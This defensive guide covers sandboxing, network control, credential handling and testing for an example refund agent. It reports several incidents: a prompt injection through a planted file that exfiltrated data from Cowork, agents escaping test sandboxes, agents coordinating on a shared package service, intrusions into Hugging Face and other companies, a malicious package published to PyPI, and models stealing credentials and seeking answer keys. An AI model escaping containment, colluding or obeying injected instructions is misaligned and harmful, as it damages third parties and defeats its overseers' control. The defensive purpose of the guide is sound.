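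Private addresses need a separate rule because a permitted name can lead to one. Addresses that begin with 10 or 192.168 belong to internal networks, 127.0.0.1 is the machine itself, and on Amazon's cloud 169.254.169.254 can supply the server's own temporary credentials. Anyone who controls a permitted domain can point it at one of these, so the proxy has to check the numeric address after the lookup and then connect to that same address. Otherwise an attacker can answer the first lookup with a public address and the next with a private one, which is called DNS rebinding. The proxy that simedw runs pins the connection to the address it checked. Codex checks the address but doesn't pin it, and OpenAI recommends another, lower-level control for anyone who expects hostile DNS servers.

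The log should record the time, the run, the destination, the rule that applied and the decision. GitHub's agent also reports each blocked address, and the command that tried to reach it, in the code change it proposes. On its own systems, OpenAI compares network decisions with the agent's record of prompts and tool calls to work out why a request happened. Logs are less useful once an attack has succeeded because, as Anthropic notes, theft through a permitted service looks like a normal authorised call. Investigating an attack can also spread it. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt that had worked in an internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up its contents.

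### The refund agent's policy

The spreadsheet tool doesn't need the network, so its sandbox gets none. The harness fetches each attachment and puts it in the tool's read-only folder. The harness needs five destinations:

| Destination | Method | Path | Credential | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `model.example` | POST | `/messages` | Key for this agent only | Get the model's next step |
| `tickets.example` | GET | `/tickets/` and the current ticket's number | Read-only key | Read the complaint and its attachments |
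| `orders.internal` | GET | `/orders/` and the current order's number | Read-only key | Look up items, prices and the email address |
| `payments.example` | GET, POST | `/refunds` | Key that permits only refunds | Issue a refund, or check whether an earlier one went through |
| `mail.example` | POST | `/send` | Key that can send but not read mail | Email the customer |

The proxy refuses and logs anything else. The order service is on the shop's internal network, so the block on private addresses needs an exception for that service's exact address and port. The harness is ordinary code and should never make a request outside this table. The policy protects against a bug in the harness or a malicious library.

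The method and path columns work only if the proxy decrypts traffic, which takes work to set up. Every program in the container has to trust the proxy's certificate, and programming languages look for certificates in different places, so simedw sets five variables. A program that doesn't find the certificate reports an error, and an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks in the code it writes. Some programs accept only their built-in certificates, so they fail regardless of these settings. An earlier version of Docker's *Network policies* describes a bypass for them, but the proxy then relays their traffic without decrypting it and can't detect domain fronting.

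Decryption also means that customers' details pass through the proxy in readable form, so a break-in there could be worse than one in the container. INNOQ's developer chose not to decrypt, mainly to avoid managing certificates, which seems reasonable for a sandbox with no critical data. The shop has more to lose and only one program to configure, so decryption is worth the trouble.

### What a permitted host allows

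When the proxy checks only the host name, an allow-list entry permits everything the agent can do at that host. If the shop listed `mail.example` without a path, a hijacked harness could read old messages or set up forwarding as well as send mail. Even a rule that includes the path permits a message to any address, because the recipient is in the request body. Unless the shop also programs the proxy to check the body, it has to rely on the harness to take the address from the order.

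The risk is greater at hosts where anyone can publish. Docker warns that an entry for `github.com` covers all the content its users upload, and that an agent could use such a site to send data out. OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex cloud has 71 entries, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. The standard list in Docker's *Local policy* includes `*.blob.core.windows.net`, where every customer of Microsoft's storage service, including any attacker who signs up, gets a subdomain. These lists save developers a lot of trial and error, but a refund agent needs almost none of the hosts on them.

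Package registries are hard for coding agents to avoid, and they bring other people's code into the sandbox. INNOQ's developer keeps two on the list and accepts that a malicious package could get in. A team can reduce the risk by permitting only downloads, or by running an internal registry of approved packages. Codex cloud downloads packages in a setup phase, then removes the environment's secrets and runs the agent, offline by default. This protects the secrets from the agent, but not from a malicious package that runs code during installation, when the secrets are present and the network is open. The shop can prepare its spreadsheet image in advance, without customer data or keys on the machine, and leave registries off the list.

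Attackers can extract data even through a company's own service. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product, had to permit traffic to Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was a permitted destination. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers found the weakness in Claude Code in October 2025. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor reported that Cowork had it too.

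Anthropic now recommends thinking of an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", since every function at a permitted domain is open to attack. To fix the flaw, it added a proxy inside Cowork's VM that decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests with the token created for that VM's session, so requests that carry an attacker's key are rejected. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the VM because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But a program that took full control of the VM could presumably interfere with the proxy.

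### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent that can run shell commands can search for credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists configuration files, login keys, process information and logs among the places a hijacked agent could look. The agent could then post what it found in a public comment on a site the allow-list permits. GitHub's design for agent workflows therefore keeps tool credentials in a separate container and routes the agent's calls to the model through a proxy.

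The proxy can add each credential after the request has left the sandbox. In the shop, the harness would send the refund request with a placeholder such as `not-a-real-key`, and the proxy would replace the placeholder with the real key before forwarding the request to the payment service. A script that printed every setting in the container would not reveal the real key. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes this method and ties each key to named domains, so the proxy won't attach a payment key to a request for another site.

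Replacing the credential also helps against the attack on Cowork. If a hijacked program sent an attacker's key in the usual header, the proxy would overwrite it, and any uploaded files would go to the shop's account. Some services also accept keys elsewhere in a request, so it is safer for the proxy to refuse any request without the placeholder or with a second key.

A hijacked agent can still use a key it can't read. Docker, for example, lets programs in a sandbox request signatures made with a login key that stays on the host. They can't copy the key, but they can keep using it for as long as the connection lasts. This is why each key in the shop's policy permits so little. If the payment key could also send money to bank accounts, keeping it at the proxy would prevent its theft but might not prevent an unauthorised payment.

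Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. In simedw's system, each run gets a temporary token that records the customer and what the run may do, and the proxy checks the token before adding any real key. The shop could issue a token for one ticket and its order, valid for ten minutes. The proxy could enforce the policy's "current order" entry by refusing requests for anyone else's order. The agent can read this token, but a stolen copy would work only through the proxy and for the same order, until it expired. Cowork similarly gives each VM session a token with reduced rights, which Anthropic can cancel without cancelling the user's own login.

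Some of Docker's defaults make keys available to more sandboxes, or for longer, than a team might expect. Docker makes a stored key available to every sandbox unless the user limits it to one. When Docker's proxy fetches a key from an outside password store, it keeps a copy for 55 minutes by default, so an agent may be able to use the key for almost an hour after an administrator deletes it from the store. Cancelling the key at the payment service immediately stops the agent from using it.

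### Defaults in Codex, Copilot and Docker

The products differ in what an agent can reach by default. Most of the documentation is undated, so the table gives the month when each description was current.

| Product | Current in | Default network access | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | June 2026 | None | Turning on access without the separate proxy feature permits every destination |
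| Codex cloud | May 2026 | None for the agent | Setup scripts have full internet access |
| Copilot cloud agent | August 2026 | A recommended list of package sites, plus GitHub's own hosts | The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps |
| Docker sandboxes on the user's computer | August 2026 | The user must choose a preset: Open, Balanced or Locked Down | Locked Down also blocks the model provider |
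| Docker's hosted platform | November 2026 | Any host, through a policy named Open | Adding a stricter policy doesn't narrow access |

On Docker's hosted platform, the permissions in all selected policies add up. A user who selects the Balanced policy while Open still applies can reach every host that no rule explicitly denies. An allow-list has no effect until the account stops applying Open automatically.

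In March 2026, a new local Docker sandbox could by default reach the whole internet except private addresses, and hostnames on its allow-list skipped the private-address check. By August, users had to choose a preset. The University of Cambridge advises its developers to start with the Balanced preset and add access for each project as needed.

Repository administrators on GitHub can turn off the Copilot cloud agent's firewall or add their own allowed destinations unless their organisation prevents it. GitHub gave organisations this central control in April 2026 but left the choices with each repository by default (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). A company that assumes the firewall is on should therefore check every repository or set the rule centrally.

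Codex has the strictest defaults of the three, but a coding agent without network access will soon need exceptions. OpenAI's staff run it with a list of expected destinations, a block on the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and an approval step for unfamiliar domains. The refund agent calls the same five services on every ticket, so the shop can block unfamiliar domains instead of asking for approval, and have someone read the log in the morning. Before the agent goes live, the shop should also test the rules from inside the sandbox, since a setting that looks correct on a configuration page may not be in effect.

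## Checking that the sandbox holds

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems from test environments that should have had no internet access. Both companies were measuring how well the models could attack software, so they had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic's models got out because a misunderstanding had left the internet connection open. OpenAI's environment blocked direct connections, but its agents got out through a service they had permission to use. Trying to open a public website from inside the environment would have revealed the open connection at Anthropic, but it would have missed the route through the permitted service at OpenAI.

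### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI ran the agents' code in containers. The code needed software packages, so the containers could reach an internal service, built on a product called Artifactory, that stored copies of packages from public registries. This is a sensible way to keep containers off those registries, but the service itself could connect to the outside, and many containers shared one credential for it.

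OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent in training was given an ordinary task, completing a spreadsheet, but couldn't open the Google Drive files it needed. It tried to make the package service reach them, failed, and left a file behind in the service. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were using a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

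| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents posting messages and reaching the internet | Work continued |
| 27 June | An agent scanning the internal network, traced to a security test called ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and agents had administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
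| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym |

On-call staff had known about the message board since 27 June, but OpenAI says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response in early July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The cryptographer Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the team that saw the messages in May did nothing about them.

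The rebuild closed the flaws OpenAI knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed, which a routine test would have recorded as a pass. About 35 hours later an agent reached the internet, and agents went on to exploit a previously unknown flaw in the service.

The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test, which they inferred might be there. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and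 the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model.

Each agent had its own sandbox, but the shared service let them work together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports from the same investigation that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI chose the period, so these counts leave out May and June.

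OpenAI has since moved its research containers into small VMs and removed Artifactory from that environment. It is also putting high-risk work behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. An agent should then be unable to escape through a flaw in just one layer.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents across six of the runs. All three happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but it did.

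In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

| Model | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python; 15 systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's systems |
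| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

A company can't count on the victims of a sandbox failure to report it. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its security tests that day and identified the first three incidents the next day. It reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

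The first search missed the January run because it relied on an AI agent to decide which transcripts had internet access. Anthropic found the gap in August while collecting records for METR. It then ran a mechanical scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The shop's proxy log would make such a search unnecessary, since any request outside the five permitted destinations is easy to spot in the log.

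Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly, dismissing considerable evidence that their targets were real. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

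Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused the external tests, moved its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation and added monitoring that can intervene during a run. Outside testers must now commit to verifying the sandbox before every evaluation.

### A check before every run

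The shop can build a similar check into the harness. It needs a test server on the public internet that the shop owns, with a web page and a DNS server that log every request they receive. The check has six steps:

1. Load the test page from an ordinary computer, to make sure the server is up.
2. From inside the sandbox, call every permitted destination. Each call must succeed.
3. From the same place, try to reach the test server by name, by numeric address and through a DNS lookup. Each attempt must fail.
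4. Try the indirect routes, by asking each permitted service to contact the test server or to pass a file to another sandbox.
5. Compare the logs of the proxy and the test server with the expected results.
6. Start the agent only if everything matches.

The test must run under the same user account and network settings as the agent, because a test from an administrator's laptop shows only what the laptop can reach. It must also cover any other machine the agent can use, since in Anthropic's exercises, machines that Claude reached during the run also had open connections. The test must separately try to get out through DNS. Green writes that in September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS to reach a remote chatbot.

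The test server's log matters most for indirect routes, because a shared service might send a request out without passing the reply back. From inside the sandbox, that would look like a failed connection.

Testing the permitted destinations shouldn't cost money or bother customers. The harness can read an old refund instead of issuing a new one, and it can send the mail service a request with no recipient, which the service will reject. For the refund agent, a short version might look like this:

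| Test from inside | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The harness calls the model and reads a test ticket, its order and an old refund | Everything arrives | A refusal or a timeout |
| The harness sends the mail service a request with no recipient | The mail service rejects it | The proxy blocks it, or nothing answers |
| The harness asks for another customer's order | The proxy refuses | The order arrives |
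| The harness contacts the test server by name, by number and by DNS lookup | The server logs nothing | The server logs any request |
| The harness asks the model provider to open the test page | The server logs nothing | The server logs a visit from the provider |
| The spreadsheet tool tries all five services and the proxy | Every attempt fails | Any connection opens |
| A script leaves a file, and a script for the next ticket looks for it | It finds nothing | It finds the file |

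A shop could easily overlook the model provider as a route for data to leave the sandbox. If web search runs on the provider's servers, a request to the permitted `/messages` path could make those servers contact an outside site with a customer's details in the URL. The shop would have to turn off web search in its account or have the proxy reject requests that enable it.

If any check fails, the agent should not start, and a check that crashes counts as a failure. Staff will be tempted to override the block when tickets are piling up, so an override should require a named person and leave a record.

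The shop should also repeat the full check after any change to the infrastructure, even while the agent is running. Such changes include a new tool, a proxy update, a replaced credential or a move to another server. OpenAI warns that gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. An outside service can also change without notice, so the check before every run is still necessary when the shop has changed nothing.

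### Letting a model try to get out

A fixed list of escape routes covers only those its author thought of, so Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model look for others. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. The testers then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the whole test runs inside a second sandbox, so an agent that escapes the first is still in a closed environment. The testers need to check the outer sandbox first, by the same method.

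Leading models are good enough at escaping sandboxes to be useful for testing them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that they reliably exploit common mistakes such as an exposed Docker control socket, excessive privileges and software that lacks recent security fixes. They succeed more often when testers let them work longer. AISI has published its test, SandboxEscapeBench, for others to use.

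A sandbox can also reveal too much to an agent that never escapes it. In another experiment, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox that could reach only language models, through internal proxies. When asked to find out what it could about its situation, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and pieced together part of the cloud infrastructure. The shop's testers should record what the model learns as well as whether it escapes, since an attacker who hijacks the agent could learn the same things.

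Anthropic recommends testing at length because some evaluations run thousands of times. A short test would probably miss an escape that happens once in 1,000 runs, but over 3,000 runs of real work the chance of at least one is 95%. Telling the model to escape should make an escape more likely on each run, so a short test should reveal more this way than by watching the agent do normal work. The model used in the test should be at least as capable as the one that will handle tickets. If the provider's safeguards block the task, the shop could hire a testing firm.

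### Wording the limits

Anthropic asks its partners to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in bounds, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone misconfigures a firewall, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the model has to reconcile it with what it observes. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

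The investigation reran the models from points in the original transcripts with parts of the evidence changed. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Clearer signs that it was not in a simulation made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Good wording takes little effort and is worth having, but a team can't know in advance how far its own model will follow it.

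O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested Anthropic's models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures cut this by up to 96%. The measures they discuss include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool to report weaknesses. If a model starts at one case in three, a 96% reduction would still leave about one in 75. The scenarios were designed to tempt the model, so a refund agent should face such a choice far less often.

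The shop's prompt could read: "Use only the tools listed here. Do not contact any other service, even if one responds. If you find access you did not expect, or cannot finish the ticket, call the stop tool and explain why." The stop tool has to work, because agents are more likely to probe their surroundings when their work is blocked. The early Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after failing to abort its task.

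### Monitoring, tripwires and stopping

Live monitoring means checking the agent's actions while it works, early enough to intervene. Anthropic's new monitor looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags a tool call, it stops the call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

Both companies have given their own estimates of how well other safeguards would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says the automatic reviewer in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two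 of the three incidents it studied in depth.

The companies made these estimates after learning what to look for, so the estimates probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. OpenAI's estimate also gives little indication of what staff would have done with the warning. A tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and people let the test continue.

Anthropic reports that a monitor reviewing transcripts after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor should therefore give more weight to network records than to the agent's explanation of them. This is easy for the shop, because its harness never needs more than five destinations and a single refused request is enough to stop the agent.

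A tripwire is a decoy that no legitimate task touches. The shop could leave a fake payment key in the sandbox and create an order that belongs to no customer. Using the key or looking up the order sets off an alarm, and false alarms should be rare. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with automated programs that regularly test whether the controls still work.

Someone also has to act on the alarm. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. A team testing a refund agent can pause it before investigating, because customers would wait only a little longer for their refunds, while an agent left running could keep paying money out.

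It is hard to stop every run. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but they later found another version running and stopped it on 29 July. Anything an agent has stored also remains after its run ends. On 19 July, agents from a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access.

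The shop's stop control should therefore end the harness and every sandbox, cancel the agent's credentials at the five services, and preserve the logs and files for investigation. Staff should check separately with the payment service about refunds already sent. They should rehearse all of this with test orders, both day and night, and measure the time from the alarm to the last outbound request. A rehearsal will also show whether the person on call has the authority and the passwords to stop the agent.

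### Whether a sandbox is enough

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a split among specialists over what caused the incidents. Many security practitioners blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Much of the AI safety community saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend, and expects the problem to grow as models improve. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quotes, sides with the practitioners. He believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with the right harness, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

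The record supports much of this criticism. OpenAI gave many containers the same credential, resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over a central service, and ran machines with a publicly known kernel flaw, which agents exploited on 19 July. However, the agents found several flaws in Artifactory that nobody had reported before, and installing updates promptly doesn't protect against unreported flaws.

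Stronger isolation has weaknesses too. In August the security firm Trail of Bits tested VMs against GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with advanced hacking skills. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the firm's conclusion that a standard VM can't hold such an agent. Running the VM with a display gave the agent more code to attack. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker, the stripped-down VM, provided some containment but had vulnerabilities. A small VM remains a good choice for the shop's spreadsheet tool, but someone has to install security fixes quickly and remove every device the tool doesn't need.

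Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they don't think the problem of controlling ever more capable agents is solved. They would spend additional money on control before alignment. Anthropic argues that secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers, and that the model should behave well when the others fail. Under either view, a company still needs to run the connection test.

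Isolating each agent separately doesn't remove the risk that agents will pass harmful instructions to one another. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green notes that OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these changed what the recipients did. He argues that if email or shared documents replaced the cache, personal agents would have what they need to spread a worm, a program that spreads itself from one machine to the next. The shop's agent reads tickets and sends email, so a customer's agent could pass it such instructions even if both sandboxes worked.

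In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for better alignment and stronger containment. It recommends that organisations disconnect models capable of serious hacking from the internet by default, and that an international body record containment failures. Disconnection suits a security test that needs nothing from outside, as well as the spreadsheet tool, which already has no network access.

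The refund agent as a whole can't work that way, because it has to reach the payment and mail services. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. It describes an agent that had permission to call a gym's booking system but no limit on whose reservation it could change. Similarly, the refund agent could pass every test in the table and still issue a wrong refund.

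## Testing components without calling live services

The shop can test for most repeated or wrong refunds without moving money or sending email, because only one part of the agent is a language model. The rest is ordinary code, which can be made to give the same output for the same input.

### Six parts of the refund agent

| Part | Job in the refund agent | Example test | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
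| Tool code | Looks up the item's price | The broken item gives a refund of $30 | Exactly |
| Request building | Writes the message to the payment service | The message has the right order, item and amount | Exactly |
| Response parsing | Reads the service's reply | A refusal never comes out as a success | Exactly |
| Policy checks | Apply the shop's three rules | A second refund for the same item goes no further | Exactly |
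| Loop | Passes messages, runs tool calls, stops | The run ends at the limit on steps | Exactly, with a scripted model |
| Model's choices | Picks the item and the next tool | A complaint about the $30 item leads to a refund for that item | By repeated runs |

One run of an exact test settles the matter for that input. For the model's choices, one pass is only a sample.

Separate tests also make faults easier to find. If a customer receives $50 for the $30 item, the model may have picked the wrong item or the tool code may have looked up the wrong price. Testing the tool code alone can show which happened.

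### One refund test with three stand-ins

A test double stands in for a real component during a test. For example, a customer who has already been refunded $30 might open a second ticket about the same item. Before paying, the shop's policy check retrieves the order's past refunds from the payment service and blocks the new refund if the item is listed. The test replaces the payment service with a double that returns the first refund, and it passes if no second payment request is sent.

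The simplest stand-in is a scripted reply, a fixed answer that the programmer writes. For example, when the code requests a list of earlier refunds, the stand-in always returns one entry, $30 for item 2. The test then requests a refund on item 2 and confirms that the code sends no payment request. Scripted replies are quick to write and useful for testing rare cases, such as an empty or garbled list. But a scripted reply reflects only what the programmer believes about the service. If the real list leaves out refunds that are still in progress, the code could refund an item twice even though it passed the test.

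Tests can replay a recorded exchange with the service instead of relying on the programmer's assumptions about how it replies. For example, the programmer makes a $30 refund once in the provider's test account, requests the list of refunds, removes keys and personal details, and saves the requests and replies in a file. Later tests replay the file, so the field names and formats are the real ones. However, the recording shows only how the service behaved that day, and it covers only the requests it contains. If someone changes the code to look up refunds by customer instead of by order, the test fails even if the new code is correct.

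A working imitation is a small program that keeps state. It holds an $80 charge, subtracts each refund, and rejects any request above the remaining balance. The test can now start with an empty list and handle both tickets in turn. At the end, the imitation should show one refund and a balance of $50. The same program supports other sequences, such as a legitimate $50 refund for the other item.

The imitation service has to be as permissive as the real one, which accepts two $30 refunds on an $80 charge. A careful programmer might write an imitation that rejects the second refund. The test would then pass even if somebody had deleted the shop's own policy check, because the imitation would block the refund instead. To rule this out, the programmer can switch off the policy check and confirm that the test fails, with two refunds made and $20 of the charge left.

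Many payment companies also offer test accounts, which run the company's own software without moving money. A test account can expose a misunderstanding that the shop has built into all its stand-ins. But it is slower than a stand-in, and it needs a network connection and its own key, which must not work on the live account. No bank is involved, so a refund that a bank would reject days later may look final.

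The shop could use the imitation for most tests, scripted replies for unusual cases, and the test account to check that the other two are still accurate.

### Contract tests

Suppose the payment service labels each entry in its list of refunds with `item_id`, and the provider renames the field to `line_item_id`. The shop's policy check still looks for `item_id`, finds nothing and treats the item as never refunded. It approves the second $30 refund, and the payment service pays it. Every test on the shop's computers still passes, because the scripted reply, the recording and the imitation all use the old name.

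A contract test sends the same requests to the stand-in and to the real service and compares the answers. For refunds, it could have five steps:

1. Create an $80 charge in the provider's test account.
2. Refund $30 for item 2. The service must accept.
3. List the refunds. The entry must contain an `item_id` of 2 and an amount of $30.
4. Refund $30 for item 2 again. The service must accept this too.
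5. Refund $50. The service must refuse, because only $20 is left.

The imitation has to give the same five results. After the renaming, step 3 fails against the test account, so the shop knows its code and stand-ins are out of date. The test should check only the fields the shop uses, or it will fail whenever the provider adds something harmless. It should run every night, not only after the shop's own changes.

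That leaves up to a day in which the agent could pay twice. The response parser should therefore reject any reply that lacks an expected field, so a missing `item_id` stops the refund and alerts staff. A contract test also can't detect a change the provider makes only to live accounts.

Stand-ins can also be wrong from the start. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for agent harnesses. They tried it on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. Its tests appeared to reveal 50 of them, but seven were false alarms, typically because the test data broke the harness's conventions. One test left a required field out of a tool call and then expected the harness to handle the call. HarnessTester found 43 real bugs, while the best general-purpose test generator found two. When the researchers removed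 the features that help the model follow the harness's conventions, HarnessTester found only 15.

### Scripting the model

A test can also replace the model with a stand-in that accepts the same conversation but returns replies from a prepared list. For the broken item, the list would contain five replies: read the ticket, look up the order, refund item 2, send the email, and finish. The loop, tools and policy checks run as usual against the imitation services, and the result is the same every time.

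Scripts are most useful for testing behaviour that the real model rarely shows. A script can request the same refund twice, name an item from someone else's order, add a stranger's address to the email call or keep calling tools indefinitely. The harness has to stop each of these the first time it happens, even though a good model might do none of them in a thousand runs.

The test then examines the trace, the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls, results and policy decisions. For a script that requests the $30 refund twice, the programmer could assert that:

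- the trace contains two requests from the model to refund item 2;
- the harness sent one payment request, for $30;
- the policy check refused the second request and recorded which rule applied;
- the model received that refusal as the result of its second call;
- the email went out only after the payment service had confirmed the refund.

The harness writes the trace, so a bug could make it record a refund that it never sent. The test should therefore also check the imitation service's own list of refunds. When a real model chooses the calls, the assertions should leave out details that don't matter. For example, a test that requires one exact sequence would fail if the agent harmlessly looked up the order twice.

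Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe this approach at BMW, which worked on it with Amazon's AWS. Their first case study is a prototype assistant for drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the test checks that the agent looked up the customer and called the update tool with that number. The test doesn't check the wording of the agent's answer, so the team can reuse it in another language by translating the customer's message. In another test, a scripted model handles the start of the conversation, then the real model takes over, and the test checks that the agent books an appointment for winter tyres. This lets testers reach a particular point in a long conversation without waiting for the real model to get there.

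The second case study is an agent that helps engineers find the cause of cloud failures. Its tests check that it consults the system's architecture before the error logs, because many services produce similar errors. The team imitates a fault, such as a changed firewall rule, by scripting the tools' responses instead of breaking a real system, then checks whether the agent identifies the fault.

Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found faults faster and could run tests more often. They acknowledge that the evaluation is qualitative, and that stronger evidence would need a large comparison of development with and without such tests. They report only one measurement, that the tests executed 96% of the driver assistant's code. That code is only 136 statements long, and a test can execute a line without detecting an error in it. The paper is good evidence that a company can work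 this way, but it gives little indication of how many faults the tests would catch.

Kohl and colleagues warn that a test that replaces all the interacting parts with stand-ins reveals little about how those parts interact. The quality of the stand-ins may also matter. Xiong and colleagues compared ten open-source agents by mutation testing the harness code that depends on the model's output. In mutation testing, a program inserts small faults into the code, such as swapping "more than" for "less than", and counts how many make a test fail. Tests for the coding agent Kimi Code caught 71% of the faults, and those for OpenClaw caught 53%.

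Both projects use many stand-ins. Kimi Code's developers share one set of scripted models, local servers and imitation environments, while OpenClaw's developers mostly build theirs case by case. Two projects are too few to establish the cause, but the shop risks little by writing its scripted model and imitation payment service once and using them in every test.

### Services simulated by a language model

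Writing an imitation of each service takes time, and some agents use dozens. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, a guide to testing software from AWS, describes how a language model can generate the replies instead. The software intercepts each tool call and gives the model the tool's description, the agent's arguments and the current state of the simulated service. It then checks the reply against a required format. Tools can share one state, so a booking made in one call appears in the next, which wouldn't happen with fixed replies.

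The format check doesn't catch factual errors. A simulated payment service could accept a $90 refund on an $80 order, or fail to account for an earlier refund, and its reply would still have every required field. The replies can also vary between runs, so after a failure a programmer has to work out whether the agent or the simulator was wrong. The shop's payment service follows simple arithmetic, which a small imitation gets right every time. A simulator makes more sense for tools that return varied text, such as a search engine. Strands Agents also recommends a few tests against live services for the most important paths.

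Simulation also lets researchers study dangerous behaviour without real effects. In August 2026, Anthropic described training a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. Researchers then tested it on tasks where another language model simulated every tool call. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked outside companies' simulated systems. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the researchers' account, adds that it stole credentials and was trying to obtain an answer key. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

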